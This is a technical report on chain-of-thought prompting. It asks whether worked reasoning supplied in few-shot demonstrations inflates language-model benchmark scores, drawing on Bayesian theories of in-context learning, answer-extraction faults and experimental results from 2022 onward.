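# Ground-truth reasoning in chain-of-thought demonstrations: what it measures and whether it inflates scores

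## Where the reasoning in a demonstration comes from, and what would count as inflation

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, called the prompt, then picks one, appends it and repeats. Researchers test such models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and usually report the percentage that a model gets right. Very often they put a few solved examples before the question, and on reasoning tasks these examples tend to include the working as well as the answer. If a person, a dataset or a program supplied that working, and it is correct, then the prompt contains good reasoning that the model did not produce. The resulting score may be higher than the model would have achieved by itself, or it may be just what one gets by explaining a task properly.

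### In-context learning and chain of thought

The standard vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. It used the term *in-context learning* for a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt alone, with no change to its weights (the numbers adjusted during training). In the few-shot setting, the prompt holds typically 10 to 100 solved examples, called *demonstrations*. In the zero-shot setting, it holds only an instruction in words. The paper deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training.

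Here is a prompt with one demonstration, followed by the question that the model has to answer:

> Question: A bus has 18 passengers. At the next stop 7 get off and 4 get on. How many passengers are on the bus now?
> Reasoning: 18 − 7 = 11 passengers stay on. 11 + 4 = 15.
> Answer: 15
>
> Question: A shop has 40 lamps. It sells 12 and then receives 9 more. How many lamps does it have now?
> Reasoning:

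The model continues from the last word. If it reasons correctly, it writes that 40 − 12 = 28 and 28 + 9 = 37, then answers 37. Without the two "Reasoning" lines, this would be an ordinary few-shot prompt, in which the model sees a question with its answer and must answer the next question directly. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the reasoning and reported large gains for the biggest models of the time. Reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer has since been called a *chain of thought*, or CoT.

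In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) got the model to reason without demonstrations by adding "Let's think step by step" after the test question. They called this zero-shot CoT and the older method few-shot CoT. Zero-shot CoT needs two prompts, one to obtain the reasoning and another to extract the answer in a form that a marking script can read. Few-shot CoT needs only one, because its examples already end in the right format.

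The bus problem shows that steps should come before the answer and that the answer should be a bare number. It also provides a method (subtract what leaves, add what arrives) that solves the lamp problem too. If the same method solves every question in a benchmark, a model can score well without working out what kind of problem it faces. *Structure leakage* here means information in the demonstrations about the form, length or method of the solution that lets a model score without finding these itself.

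### Notation

Write the demonstrations as

D = {(x₁, r₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, rₙ, yₙ)}

where xᵢ is a question, rᵢ the *reasoning trace* (the written steps between question and answer) and yᵢ the answer. The test question is x, without an index. For it the model must produce both a trace r and an answer y, and the probability of any such pair splits in two:

p(r, y | x, D) = p(r | x, D) · p(y | x, r, D)

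*Navigate through Enigmatic Labyrinth A Survey of Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the same split, with each factor as a product over tokens. The left factor is the probability that the model writes this reasoning, given the question and the demonstrations, D. The right factor is the probability that it then writes this answer. Because both factors depend on D, demonstrations can raise a score by leading the model to better reasoning, and also by changing how it gets from its reasoning to an answer, which includes putting the answer where the marking script extracts it.

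Most benchmarks mark only y. What counts for the score is then the total probability of the right answer over all the traces that might lead to it:

p(y | x, D) = Σᵣ p(r | x, D) · p(y | x, r, D)

Bad traces also contribute to this sum when they happen to reach the right answer. How much they contribute depends on the task. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers that LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, gave on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The reasoning was sound in 48 of them, and in the other two the model reached the right number by coincidence. A worthless argument rarely produces the exact number that a word problem requires, but it has an even chance of producing the right answer to a true-or-false question.

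### Who wrote the trace, and who knew the answer

Surveys often sort demonstrations by how much human work went into them. Chu and colleagues, for example, distinguish manual, automatic and semi-automatic construction. For judging inflation, it matters more who knew the right answer when the trace was produced, and whether anyone used the answer key (the *labels*) to make or select it.

Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked problems by hand and used them on four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. For the fifth, a multiple-choice set of algebra problems, they took four problems and their solutions from its training data. They also tried examples from the GSM8K training set, which include step-by-step solutions. Examples written by the evaluator are similar to those taken from a dataset, except that the evaluator can shape them to the test, while nobody chose the style of the dataset solutions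 with the tested model in mind.

A program can supply traces that are correct by construction. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built a dataset of such traces called PrOntoQA. Their program generates a small hierarchy of concepts (cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals), follows it upward to make a proof, and translates both into simple English. The same run produces the question, proof and label. Several other synthetic logic datasets provide reasoning chains, including RuleTaker and ProofWriter, according to *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025). In *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), each demonstration in the prompt ends with its "gold CoT", the proof that the generator produced. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, use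 similar traces that carry out a school algorithm such as column addition digit by digit, with an explicit calculation for every carry.

The remaining sources are models. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models solve each training problem ten times, then built separate sets of demonstrations from traces with correct answers, traces with wrong answers, and the first trace for each problem, whatever its answer. They also gave weaker models traces from stronger ones. Keeping only the traces that end in the correct answer is a method called reinforced in-context learning. Because this filter checks only the last line, it cannot guarantee that the remaining text reflects the process that produced the answer, as *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out.

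*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses the answer key in another way, as part of a method for training a model on its own reasoning. The model attempts every problem in a training set, with a few worked examples in its prompt, and the researchers keep the traces that reach the right answer. The model would learn nothing from the problems it fails, so for these the researchers show it the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there, a step they call *rationalization*. If the new trace reaches the answer, they delete the hint and store the trace as though the model had produced it unaided. They used these answer-conditioned traces for training, but an evaluator could also use them as demonstrations. Unlike a filtered trace, which belongs to a problem the model answered at least once, an answer-conditioned trace may belong to a problem the model has never solved,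 and may be an argument made up to fit a known conclusion.

| Source of rᵢ | Who knows the right answer | Use of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The writer, who works it out | None needed beyond the writer's own answer | Wei and colleagues, eight hand-written problems |
| Dataset solutions | Whoever wrote the dataset | Solution and label come together | Chung and colleagues, solutions supplied with the benchmark |
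| Program-generated proofs, algorithm traces | The program or algorithm | Label and trace come from the same procedure | Saparov and He; Zhou and colleagues |
| A stronger model | Nobody for certain, though the stronger model is right more often | None, unless someone adds a filter | Chung and colleagues, larger Qwen models for smaller ones |
| The tested model, unfiltered | Nobody | None | Chung and colleagues, first trace regardless of its answer |
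| The tested model, answer-filtered | The evaluator, after the model has written the trace | To keep or discard traces | Reinforced in-context learning |
| The tested model, answer-conditioned | The model, before it writes the trace | As a hint, and again as a filter | Zelikman and colleagues |

The first three rows are what people usually mean by ground-truth reasoning. This is not the same as human reasoning, because people make errors. Zelikman and colleagues had to correct a wrong answer in a set of ten hand-written examples that they took from earlier work. Correct reasoning also doesn't have to resemble or come from a person's. A PrOntoQA proof is correct, although no person reasons with one sentence for each premise and each conclusion, and a model's own trace can be correct too. If ground-truth demonstrations do better than self-generated ones in an experiment, the cause might be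 their correctness, their style, their length, or how carefully someone chose them. An experiment that changes all of these together cannot show which one caused the improvement.

### Other questions, and the test question

So far, the reasoning in the prompt has been for a different question from the one being tested, such as the bus question when the test is about the lamps. If the prompt contained correct reasoning for the lamp question, the model would only need to copy the 37. PrOntoQA uses correct reasoning both in demonstrations and for grading. Its generator makes a gold proof for every question, which goes into the prompt if the question is a demonstration. If the question is the test, the proof is kept out of the prompt, and Saparov and He compare the model's own proof against it step by step. A paper that says its evaluation uses "gold reasoning" could mean either use, and this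 report covers only its use in demonstrations.

Information about the test answer can also reach a model in less obvious ways, such as when an example has the same answer as the test question. In *CME-SpectrumBench*, Wong, Tennyson and colleagues (2026) asked models to read quantities off simulated physics data after seeing, in most cases, three examples with answers. In preliminary tests, the models sometimes just repeated an example's answer. The researchers therefore made sure that no test answer matched an example's, so that copying one could not earn credit.

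The test answer can also influence a prompt less visibly, through the choice of demonstrations. In *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, Cui and Sachan (2025) explored how much good demonstrations could help at most. For each test question, they built a set of "oracle" demonstrations by repeatedly adding the example that most increased the model's probability of answering that question correctly. The examples are all other problems, but choosing them requires the test label, which is legitimate when the aim is to explore how much demonstrations could help. With a standard method that selects examples by similarity, accuracy fell about 20% short of the oracle figure on average across the models and two datasets in the study. Part of that gap comes from better examples, and part may come from using the answer to choose them. Anyone who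 reported the oracle figure as an ordinary test score would be reporting a result that users couldn't reproduce without already knowing the answers.

### Inflation relative to a target

A score can be called inflated only relative to a claim about what it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric. For GSM8K these are multi-step mathematical reasoning, short word problems, and an exact match with the reference answer. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon. The contents of the prompt don't clearly belong to any of the three, which may be one reason they are so easily left out of the discussion. Yet *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) rightly points out that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what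 capability is. As a consequence, according to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a capability claim that omits how the testers elicited the capability is really a claim about a testing configuration.

So let S(D) be the score with demonstrations D, and let T be the quantity that somebody presents the score as measuring, on the same questions. The inflation of the score relative to T is

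I(D) = S(D) − T

which is negative when the score understates the target. There are at least three things that T might reasonably be.

**Unaided ability** is what a model does when it has the question and no help with solving it. *AGIEval* (2023), a benchmark built from human exams, assigns this target to its zero-shot tests and a different one, quick adaptation from examples, to its few-shot tests. It is tempting to go further and identify unaided ability with the zero-shot score S(∅). The comparison is certainly useful. Let g be the share of questions that a model gets wrong without demonstrations and right with them, and h the share for which the reverse happens. Then

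S(D) − S(∅) = g − h

If a model solves 60 of 100 questions zero-shot, and demonstrations win it 15 more while costing it 5 that it had, it scores 70. The net gain of 10 conceals 20 changed outcomes. (Cui and Sachan, who sort questions into those solved directly, those solved only with demonstrations and those not solved at all, found the losses too large to neglect in practice.)

But some of the 15 may be questions that the model could already have solved if it had understood what was wanted. Brown and colleagues conceded that zero-shot testing is sometimes "unfairly hard", since even a person may not be able to guess the expected format. Psychologists distinguish *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, its expression on some occasion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would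 reliably succeed when it "tried", and a system that answers the wrong question has not tried in the relevant sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that human subjects often get instructions and practice trials where models get a bare question. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) concludes that few-shot testing is probably the more productive way to probe a model's true competence, though it notes that the examples introduce effects of their own.

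This seems correct for format. A demonstration that only teaches the model to end on a bare number removes an obstacle unrelated to arithmetic, so the points it adds are not inflation. A demonstration that teaches the model to subtract and then add may inflate the score. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the ability to follow a format separately. A similar control would help here, because otherwise g combines the two kinds of gain.

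**Taught ability** is what a model does once someone has shown it a method. Chung and colleagues borrow from educational psychology the *zone of proximal development*, the range of problems that a learner cannot yet solve alone but can solve with guidance. When taught ability is the target, the demonstrations are part of what one wants to measure, so it is natural to use ground-truth reasoning in them, just as one would want a textbook to be correct. Scores can still be inflated if the model can earn them without carrying out the method, for instance by repeating an example's answer. They can also understate taught ability if the demonstration is correct but the model cannot follow it.

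**Best reachable ability** is the highest score anyone could get from the model with reasonable effort. It matters most for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines capability elicitation as finding the score that reflects what a motivated bad actor could obtain through further training, better prompts or more computation, and says there is no clear point at which to stop looking. The setup around the model can make a large difference. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of a set of real software problems with a simple surrounding program and 62.2% with the best public one. A score with ground-truth demonstrations can hardly be inflated relative to best reachable ability, so long as nothing about the test answers has leaked in, because the best reachable score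 is at least as high as any score someone has reached.

In the column-addition experiment of Zhou and colleagues, whether the score is inflated depends on what it is taken to measure. They gave Codex, a 2022 OpenAI model, three worked sums whose answers had at most five digits. It then got 90.5% of sums with 19-digit answers right, compared with 9.5% for the best competing prompt, which contained solved sums without the working. The competing prompt had already made the task and format plain, so 9.5% is a fair estimate of what Codex could do without being shown a method. As a measure of that unaided ability, 90.5% is inflated by about 81 percentage points. It is a fair measure of how well Codex could add long numbers once shown how, because the model had no 19-digit answer to copy and had to apply the procedure to much longer numbers than any in its prompt. As an estimate of the best reachable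 score, it is if anything too low, since the researchers chose not to give the model a calculator.

Few readers get to make this choice, because authors seldom state a target. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

Self-generated demonstrations make it harder to say what counts as help. Sunehag (2026) argues in *From Grind to Grasp* that comparisons of capability have to hold fixed both the information a system receives and the boundary of the system. If the boundary encloses only the model, any demonstration is outside input, even one the model wrote earlier. If it encloses the whole workflow, including the program that builds the prompts, an unfiltered self-generated demonstration is the system's own work, and a score obtained with it has some claim to be unaided.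 A ground-truth demonstration is outside help on either view. Answer-filtered and answer-conditioned demonstrations fall in between, because the model writes the text but the answer key comes from outside.

It is natural to hope that one could bypass all this by running the same test twice, with ground-truth reasoning (D_G) and with self-generated reasoning (D_S), and calling the difference inflation. But T drops out of the subtraction:

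S(D_G) − S(D_S) = I(D_G) − I(D_S)

The difference between the two scores is the same whichever ability we want to measure, so it can't show whether either score is inflated. Suppose a model gets 70% with ground-truth reasoning and 65% with its own. If we want to measure its unaided ability, and that is 60%, the scores are too high by 10 points and 5 points. If we want to measure its taught ability, and that is 75%, both scores are too low, and the ground-truth score is more accurate.

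## What theories of in-context learning predict

A theory of how demonstrations affect a model could help judge whether they inflate scores, because it might show where the extra points come from. The best-developed theory treats demonstrations as evidence about which task the model faces. On this view, they can raise a score substantially without making the model better at carrying out calculations.

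### Demonstrations as evidence about the method

The theory comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A document usually keeps to one subject and one form, so a model that has to predict the next word does better if it can infer from the earlier text what kind of document it is continuing. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a *latent concept*, written θ here. A row of demonstrations resembles a document with a single concept running through it. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the likeliest continuation of "Marie Curie was" is a nationality, although an occupation would be just as grammatical. In symbols, the model averages over concepts, and weights each by its probability given the prompt:

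p(y | x, D) = Σ_θ p(y | x, D, θ) · p(θ | x, D)

This is Bayesian inference, in which each concept has a prior probability that the demonstrations revise. The network only has to behave as though it computed these probabilities explicitly.

On a reasoning task, θ can stand for a solution method. Suppose a model has two methods for a kind of problem, and the right one has a prior probability of 0.2. Suppose also that each correct trace in the prompt is ten times as likely under the right method as under the other. The ratio is finite because the two methods may agree on some questions. The odds on the right method start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Two correct demonstrations multiply the odds by 100, to 25, which is a probability of 25/26, or about 0.96.

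The model must then carry the method out. If that takes four steps, and it gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Assume for simplicity that the other method never gives the right answer to the test question. Expected accuracy is then

- without demonstrations: 0.20 × 0.66 ≈ 13%
- with two demonstrations: 0.96 × 0.66 ≈ 63%

The score has risen by 50 points, even though the model executes each step exactly as well as before. If the test is meant to measure choosing the method, those points are inflation through structure leakage. The size of the gain depends heavily on the simplification, though. If the other method gave the right answer half the time, the same two demonstrations would raise accuracy only from 53% to 65%.

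Xie and colleagues prove that demonstrations do pick out the right concept under certain conditions. They assume that the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each), and that the language model has learned this mixture perfectly. The right concept θ* must then satisfy, against every rival θ,

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

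The left side is the evidence that one demonstration's tokens provide for θ* over θ. The right side is the error caused by a prompt not looking like a training document, in which "Mahatma Gandhi" would rarely follow "German". If the evidence is greater than the error, predictions become optimal as the number of demonstrations grows. The theorem's demonstrations have one-token answers and no reasoning. But the evidence adds up over tokens, so a reasoning trace should help as long as its tokens differ from what the rival methods would produce.

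### What demonstrated steps add

Later work also models the reasoning steps in demonstrations. *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (2024) proves that a perfectly pretrained model still performs Bayesian averaging over tasks when its demonstrations include reasoning. The proof assumes that the training data has the same multi-step structure as the prompts, which comes close to assuming what we want to explain.

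Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, drop this assumption. They suppose instead that the model has learned the individual steps and must infer from the prompt how to combine them. Their measure of *ambiguity* is one minus the probability of the most probable task. With n demonstrations that contain only answers, ambiguity contributes an error of at most about

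(c · ε)ⁿ · A(x)

where A(x) is the ambiguity of the bare question, c is the largest ratio between the prior probabilities of any two tasks, and ε is small when every demonstration is clear. (A further factor, for imperfect separation between examples, is left out here.) With reasoning, the exponent becomes nK, where K reflects the number of steps in which any two candidate methods must differ. If the base is one half, there are two demonstrations and K is 3, the power falls from 0.25 to about 0.016. This overstates the benefit somewhat, because the bound for reasoning also has a constant in front that grows with n. The steps have to be clear enough to outweigh it. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), which restates these bounds, adds that the error shrinks geometrically only if the base stays below one as demonstrations are added. Since the least clear step sets ε, one muddled demonstration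 can weaken the guarantee for the whole prompt.

In the theorem about reasoning, the target is the method that the demonstrated steps most strongly indicate, whether or not that method is correct. If every demonstration clearly used the same wrong method, the bound would describe convergence on that method.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, reach a similar result in a different way. They assume that any two tasks produce distinguishable data and that pretraining yields the ideal Bayesian predictor. The gap between the model's prediction and the right one is then at most β·e^(−αn), for positive constants α and β, once n is large enough. This bound holds even if the prompt contains a wrong instruction, such as a minus sign in every problem when the answers come from adding, but it fails if each demonstration has a different wrong instruction.

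They also tested clarity with two sets of demonstrations. The task was to name a sport for a given country. One set paired each country with a distinctive sport. The other used sports that were merely connected with the country, so the examples were true but fit several rules, which made them poor evidence of what the evaluator wanted. With eight demonstrations, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 56% with the distinctive set and 16% with the ambiguous one.

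The strongest formal case for correct steps concerns training, not prompting. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, ask how many examples a learner needs in order to predict the last token of a T-step chain. If the examples show only final answers, the number can grow in proportion to T. If they show the full chain, it is at most

(C/e) · (log(1/e) + log(1/δ))

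where e is the error allowed, δ the chance of failure, and C a constant that depends on how rich the class of candidate functions is. T does not appear at all. The result carries over to prompts only by analogy, and it relies on every chain coming from the very function that the learner is trying to learn. A trace that the learner wrote itself comes from its current guess.

### Carrying the method out

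The worked example kept the choice of method apart from its execution. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, give a general version of this separation. Their example is 7 × 26, which one can break into 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. A *chain rule* determines which small question comes next, and the model answers each one. They prove that

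reasoning risk ≤ trajectory-mismatch risk + oracle-trajectory risk

The oracle-trajectory risk is the error on the last small question when all the earlier answers were correct. The trajectory-mismatch risk arises because the model's earlier answers may be wrong, which can lead it to a different last question. For example, if it calculates 7 × 2 as 15, every later answer can be wrong too. Depending on how strongly each step amplifies errors, the bound on the mismatch stays constant, grows linearly or grows exponentially with the number of steps. Without some limit on this amplification, the mismatch can be arbitrarily large even for a model that is very close to correct on every small question.

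Zhang and colleagues do not model demonstrations. In their terms, a ground-truth trace can supply a good chain rule, but it is useful only if the model itself can answer the small questions the trace leads to. Tong and colleagues bound the error by a sum over steps, in which each term depends on how well the model does that step and how clearly the demonstrations identify it. They then taught a small Llama model to add seven-digit numbers. Splitting each sum into six-digit and one-digit parts, which the model had mastered, helped substantially. Splitting it into steps that still required seven-digit addition did worse than demonstrations with no reasoning, and results got worse as they added more of these demonstrations. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they had trained the model on 500,000 examples of the first split, but it still illustrates how a valid decomposition can lower a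 score.

What about steps that are wrong? Cui, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, study a toy problem in which each question xᵢ leads to an intermediate value zᵢ, and then to an answer yᵢ that equals zᵢ plus noise. Their model is a transformer with a single simplified attention layer, which predicts

ŷ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (a · xᵢᵀx + b · zᵢẑ), with a + b = 1

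Here ẑ is the intermediate value that the model computes for the test question from the demonstrated zᵢ. An error in zᵢ therefore enters the calculation twice, while an error in yᵢ enters only once. Cui and colleagues conclude that random errors in the demonstrated steps do more damage than errors in the demonstrated answers, and their simulations support this.

They also tried prompts for real models that showed a wrong solution, labelled it as wrong, explained the mistake and then gave the correct solution. This usually helped. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rose from 56.5% to 61.2% on a task about tracking shuffled objects, but only to 57.6% without the explanation. These prompts don't test the theory, which concerns errors that nobody has pointed out, but the results show that a prompt containing only correct reasoning is not always the best one.

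The separation between method and execution is itself an idealisation. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, solve a case in which demonstrations affect both. Their model estimates the weights w of a linear regression, and each reasoning step refines the last estimate. After t steps the remaining error is

w − ŵₜ = (I − AS/α)ᵗ w

where pretraining determines A, the examples in the prompt determine S, and α is the number of examples per unknown weight. Pretraining on too few tasks makes the iteration unstable, so that longer reasoning increases the error. If pretraining was varied enough but α is below one, the error levels off above zero however long the model reasons. Their demonstrations contain questions and answers but no reasoning, so the result bears on how many demonstrations a model needs and not on the quality of the steps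 in them.

### Correct steps or familiar steps

These theories support two opposed predictions about ground-truth and self-generated reasoning. The first is that ground-truth reasoning should do better because it carries more information about the method. A step in a proof by Jiao and colleagues shows that reading text sampled from the model's own distribution leaves the probability of each task unchanged on average. An ideal Bayesian model therefore gains nothing, on average, from adding one of its own unfiltered traces to the prompt.

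Suppose that a trace in the worked example can take two forms, one ten times more likely under the right method and the other ten times more likely under the wrong one. The model writes the first form about 25% of the time, and reading it back raises the probability of the right method to 0.71. It writes the second form about 75% of the time, and reading that back lowers the probability to 0.02. The average probability is still 0.2, and expected accuracy is still 13%. This argument does not apply to filtering by answer, because the answer key adds information the model did not have.

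The opposite prediction starts from how easily a model can use the text. Chung and colleagues argue that a model's own traces are easier for it to condition on and reuse as a procedure, since they come from the distribution it already writes from. In their experiments, as often in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (2022), model-written traces did better than supplied ones. The formal theories leave room for this. In Xie and colleagues' condition, unfamiliar transitions count against the evidence. Jiao and colleagues extend their bound to demonstrations whose wording or logic departs from the training data, and the main part of the added penalty is

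3nM(s + Δ)

where s measures the departure in wording, Δ the departure in the mix of methods, and M is at least the reciprocal of the prompt's probability under the training distribution. More demonstrations reduce the ambiguity term and increase this one. Since the whole expression is only an upper bound, that doesn't prove that the actual error grows.

In the worked example, which prediction holds can depend on how well the model executes steps in an unfamiliar style and on the number of demonstrations. Suppose that filtered self-generated traces are weaker evidence, each only four times likelier under the right method than under a wrong one. Two of them raise the right method's probability to 0.8, for an accuracy of 52%. Ground-truth traces gave 63%, assuming the model executes steps as accurately in a textbook's style as in its own. If imitating the textbook lowers its accuracy per step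 from 90% to 85%, that score falls to 50%, slightly below the score for self-generated traces. With five demonstrations of each kind, the gap widens to 65% against 52%, because either kind is then enough to identify the method and the scores differ only through execution. If the model handles unfamiliar styles well, ground-truth traces score higher with two demonstrations, and the two kinds score almost the same with five.

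### How far this applies to large models

None of these quantities is easy to measure in a large model, and the theorems give little idea of their size. Jiao and colleagues rightly object that earlier theories assumed perfect pretraining, and they bound the pretraining error instead. But their bound grows with the vocabulary size raised to a power slightly above the context length, and it rules nothing out until it falls below one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of only ten, that would take something like 10²²⁵ training tokens, ignoring hidden constants. It is safer to take such results as showing which factors matter and in which direction.

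Even in small experiments, networks depart from ideal reasoning. Xie and colleagues trained networks on artificial text that matched their theory. As predicted, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. But reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, whereas order would barely affect an ideal reasoner. Networks of 12 and 16 layers predicted the training text equally well but scored 81% and 85% in context, a difference that a theory of the training distribution alone cannot explain. In-context learning failed on concepts absent from training. Jiao and colleagues' theory does allow for new combinations of familiar steps. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models in practical use.

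The prior has probably changed most since 2021. The Bayesian theories describe only pretraining, but current reasoning models are also trained extensively to solve problems. If that training has raised the prior probability of the right method from 0.2 to 0.95, the model in the worked example scores 62% without demonstrations and 66% with two. If copying an unfamiliar style then caused even a drop from 90% to 88% in its accuracy per step, it would score 60% with correct demonstrations, lower than with none.

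## Scores with and without reasoning demonstrations

Experiments roughly support the prediction that demonstrations help less once a model tends to choose the right method by itself. In 2022, worked examples tripled a leading model's score on school word problems. Most of the recent models tested on mathematics do about as well or better when simply asked to reason, without examples.

### The gains of 2022

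The best-known result of Wei and colleagues concerns PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. It solved 18% of GSM8K problems when its eight demonstrations gave only answers, and 57% when they also included hand-written reasoning. Putting the reasoning after the answer worked about as well as leaving it out, so correct reasoning in the prompt helped only when the model reasoned before answering. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more improved. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than they did with answer-only demonstrations.

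Those 39 points are not the gain over having no demonstrations, because the baseline had them too. They also combine two changes, since PaLM both saw correct reasoning and wrote out reasoning of its own. Kojima and colleagues separated the two. These are their results, in percent, for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time:

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
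| Eight demonstrations with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step", no demonstrations | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight demonstrations with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The sentence "Let's think step by step" raised the score about four fifths of the way from the lowest to the highest in each column. It contains no information about the problems, so it cannot have taught the model how to solve them. Demonstrations with correct reasoning added another 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems. With two demonstrations instead of eight, the GSM8K score was 41.3%, hardly more than with the sentence alone. PaLM scored 43.0% on GSM8K with the sentence, so about 14 of the 39 points it gained came from something demonstrations provide beyond a request to reason.

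Some of that remainder was probably specific to the task. Kojima and colleagues report that scores with reasoning demonstrations fell when the examples and the test contained different types of question. But the remainder could also include points for writing answers in a form the marking script could read.

### How a format fault can look like better reasoning

Suppose a model given no demonstrations reasons correctly on 80 of 100 word problems. On the lamp problem, it puts 37 in a box, as instructed, then adds that this is 3 fewer than the shop started with. The marking script takes the last number in the text and records 3. If the script misreads 30 of the 80 correct answers in a similar way, the model scores 50%.

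If the evaluator then adds demonstrations that all stop at the answer, the model stops making remarks, and the script reads every answer correctly. If the demonstrations also distract the model slightly, so that it reasons correctly on only 76 problems, its score rises by 26 points to 76%, even though its reasoning is slightly worse.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that OpenCompass, an open-source program for running benchmarks, took the last number of each GSM8K response as the answer, even though the prompt told models to put the answer in a box. In one case the model had boxed the correct answer, 6, and the script recorded 12. Demonstrations consistently scored higher than a bare request to reason until Cheng and colleagues corrected this, after which the bare request scored higher. That comparison was uneven because they corrected only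 the scores without demonstrations, but they corrected both sides in later experiments and got much the same result.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures this more directly by scoring the same GSM8K outputs in two ways. The first used a rule that looked for the answer in the dataset's own format, a row of hash signs followed by a number. The second asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number. Under the rule, the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, rose from 3.0% with one demonstration to 81.1% with sixteen. Under the second method, it fell from 86.9% to 84.5%. With one demonstration, 96.5% of the outputs lacked the format that the rule required.

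Kojima and colleagues reported a similar case in 2022. They tested their model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, with two wordings of the request for a final answer. Without reasoning, it scored 12.7% with the first wording and 54.3% with the second. Guessing would get about half right, so the lower score probably reflects answers that the script couldn't read. With "Let's think step by step", the same two wordings gave 54.8% and 52.3%. Reasoning therefore appears to raise the score by 42 points or lower it by 2, depending on how the final answer is requested.

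*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tests models that process speech and other audio, and scores format separately from task performance, as Bean and colleagues recommend. One model followed the format instructions in 66.8% of cases without examples and 98.0% with one example. But task performance stayed mostly stable, even when the examples included reasoning from a stronger model.

### Recent models on school mathematics

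Cheng and colleagues measured what demonstrations add once answers are marked correctly. They tested instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They used all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and all 5,000 in MATH, a harder set from school competitions. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step, and some also included eight examples from the training data. They chose the examples in seven ways, including at random, by similarity to the test question and by the complexity of the solution.

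For most of the stronger models, none of these methods clearly beat using no examples. Some settings scored higher on GSM8K by around 0.2 percentage points, or about three problems, but nearly all scored lower on MATH. Traces from stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, generally worked better than the usual examples and occasionally better than none, as when the 72-billion-parameter Qwen was given six traces from Qwen2.5-Max on MATH. Cheng and colleagues conclude that examples now mainly serve to align the answer's format.

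They also suggest, based on experiments with damaged demonstrations and maps of attention (the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of its text), that strong models largely ignore the examples. "Ignore" seems too strong given their own error counts. Llama-3.1-8B got 91 GSM8K problems wrong both with and without demonstrations, 92 only without and 91 only with. The net gain was one problem, but 183 outcomes changed. In the notation introduced earlier, g and h were both about 7%. Many of these changes may be arbitrary, since almost any alteration to a prompt can change the result on a borderline problem. Finding out how many were real help or harm would require comparing them with the changes that an irrelevant alteration produces.

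Demonstrations did significantly improve the scores of the weaker models, Llama-3.2-1B and the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wei and colleagues, who found gains only in the largest models of their day, because their baseline contained no reasoning, while Cheng and colleagues' baseline already asked for it. The two results also fit together if demonstrations help most in a middle range, where a model can carry out the steps but doesn't reliably produce them unprompted, and if early small models were below that range and most current models are above it.

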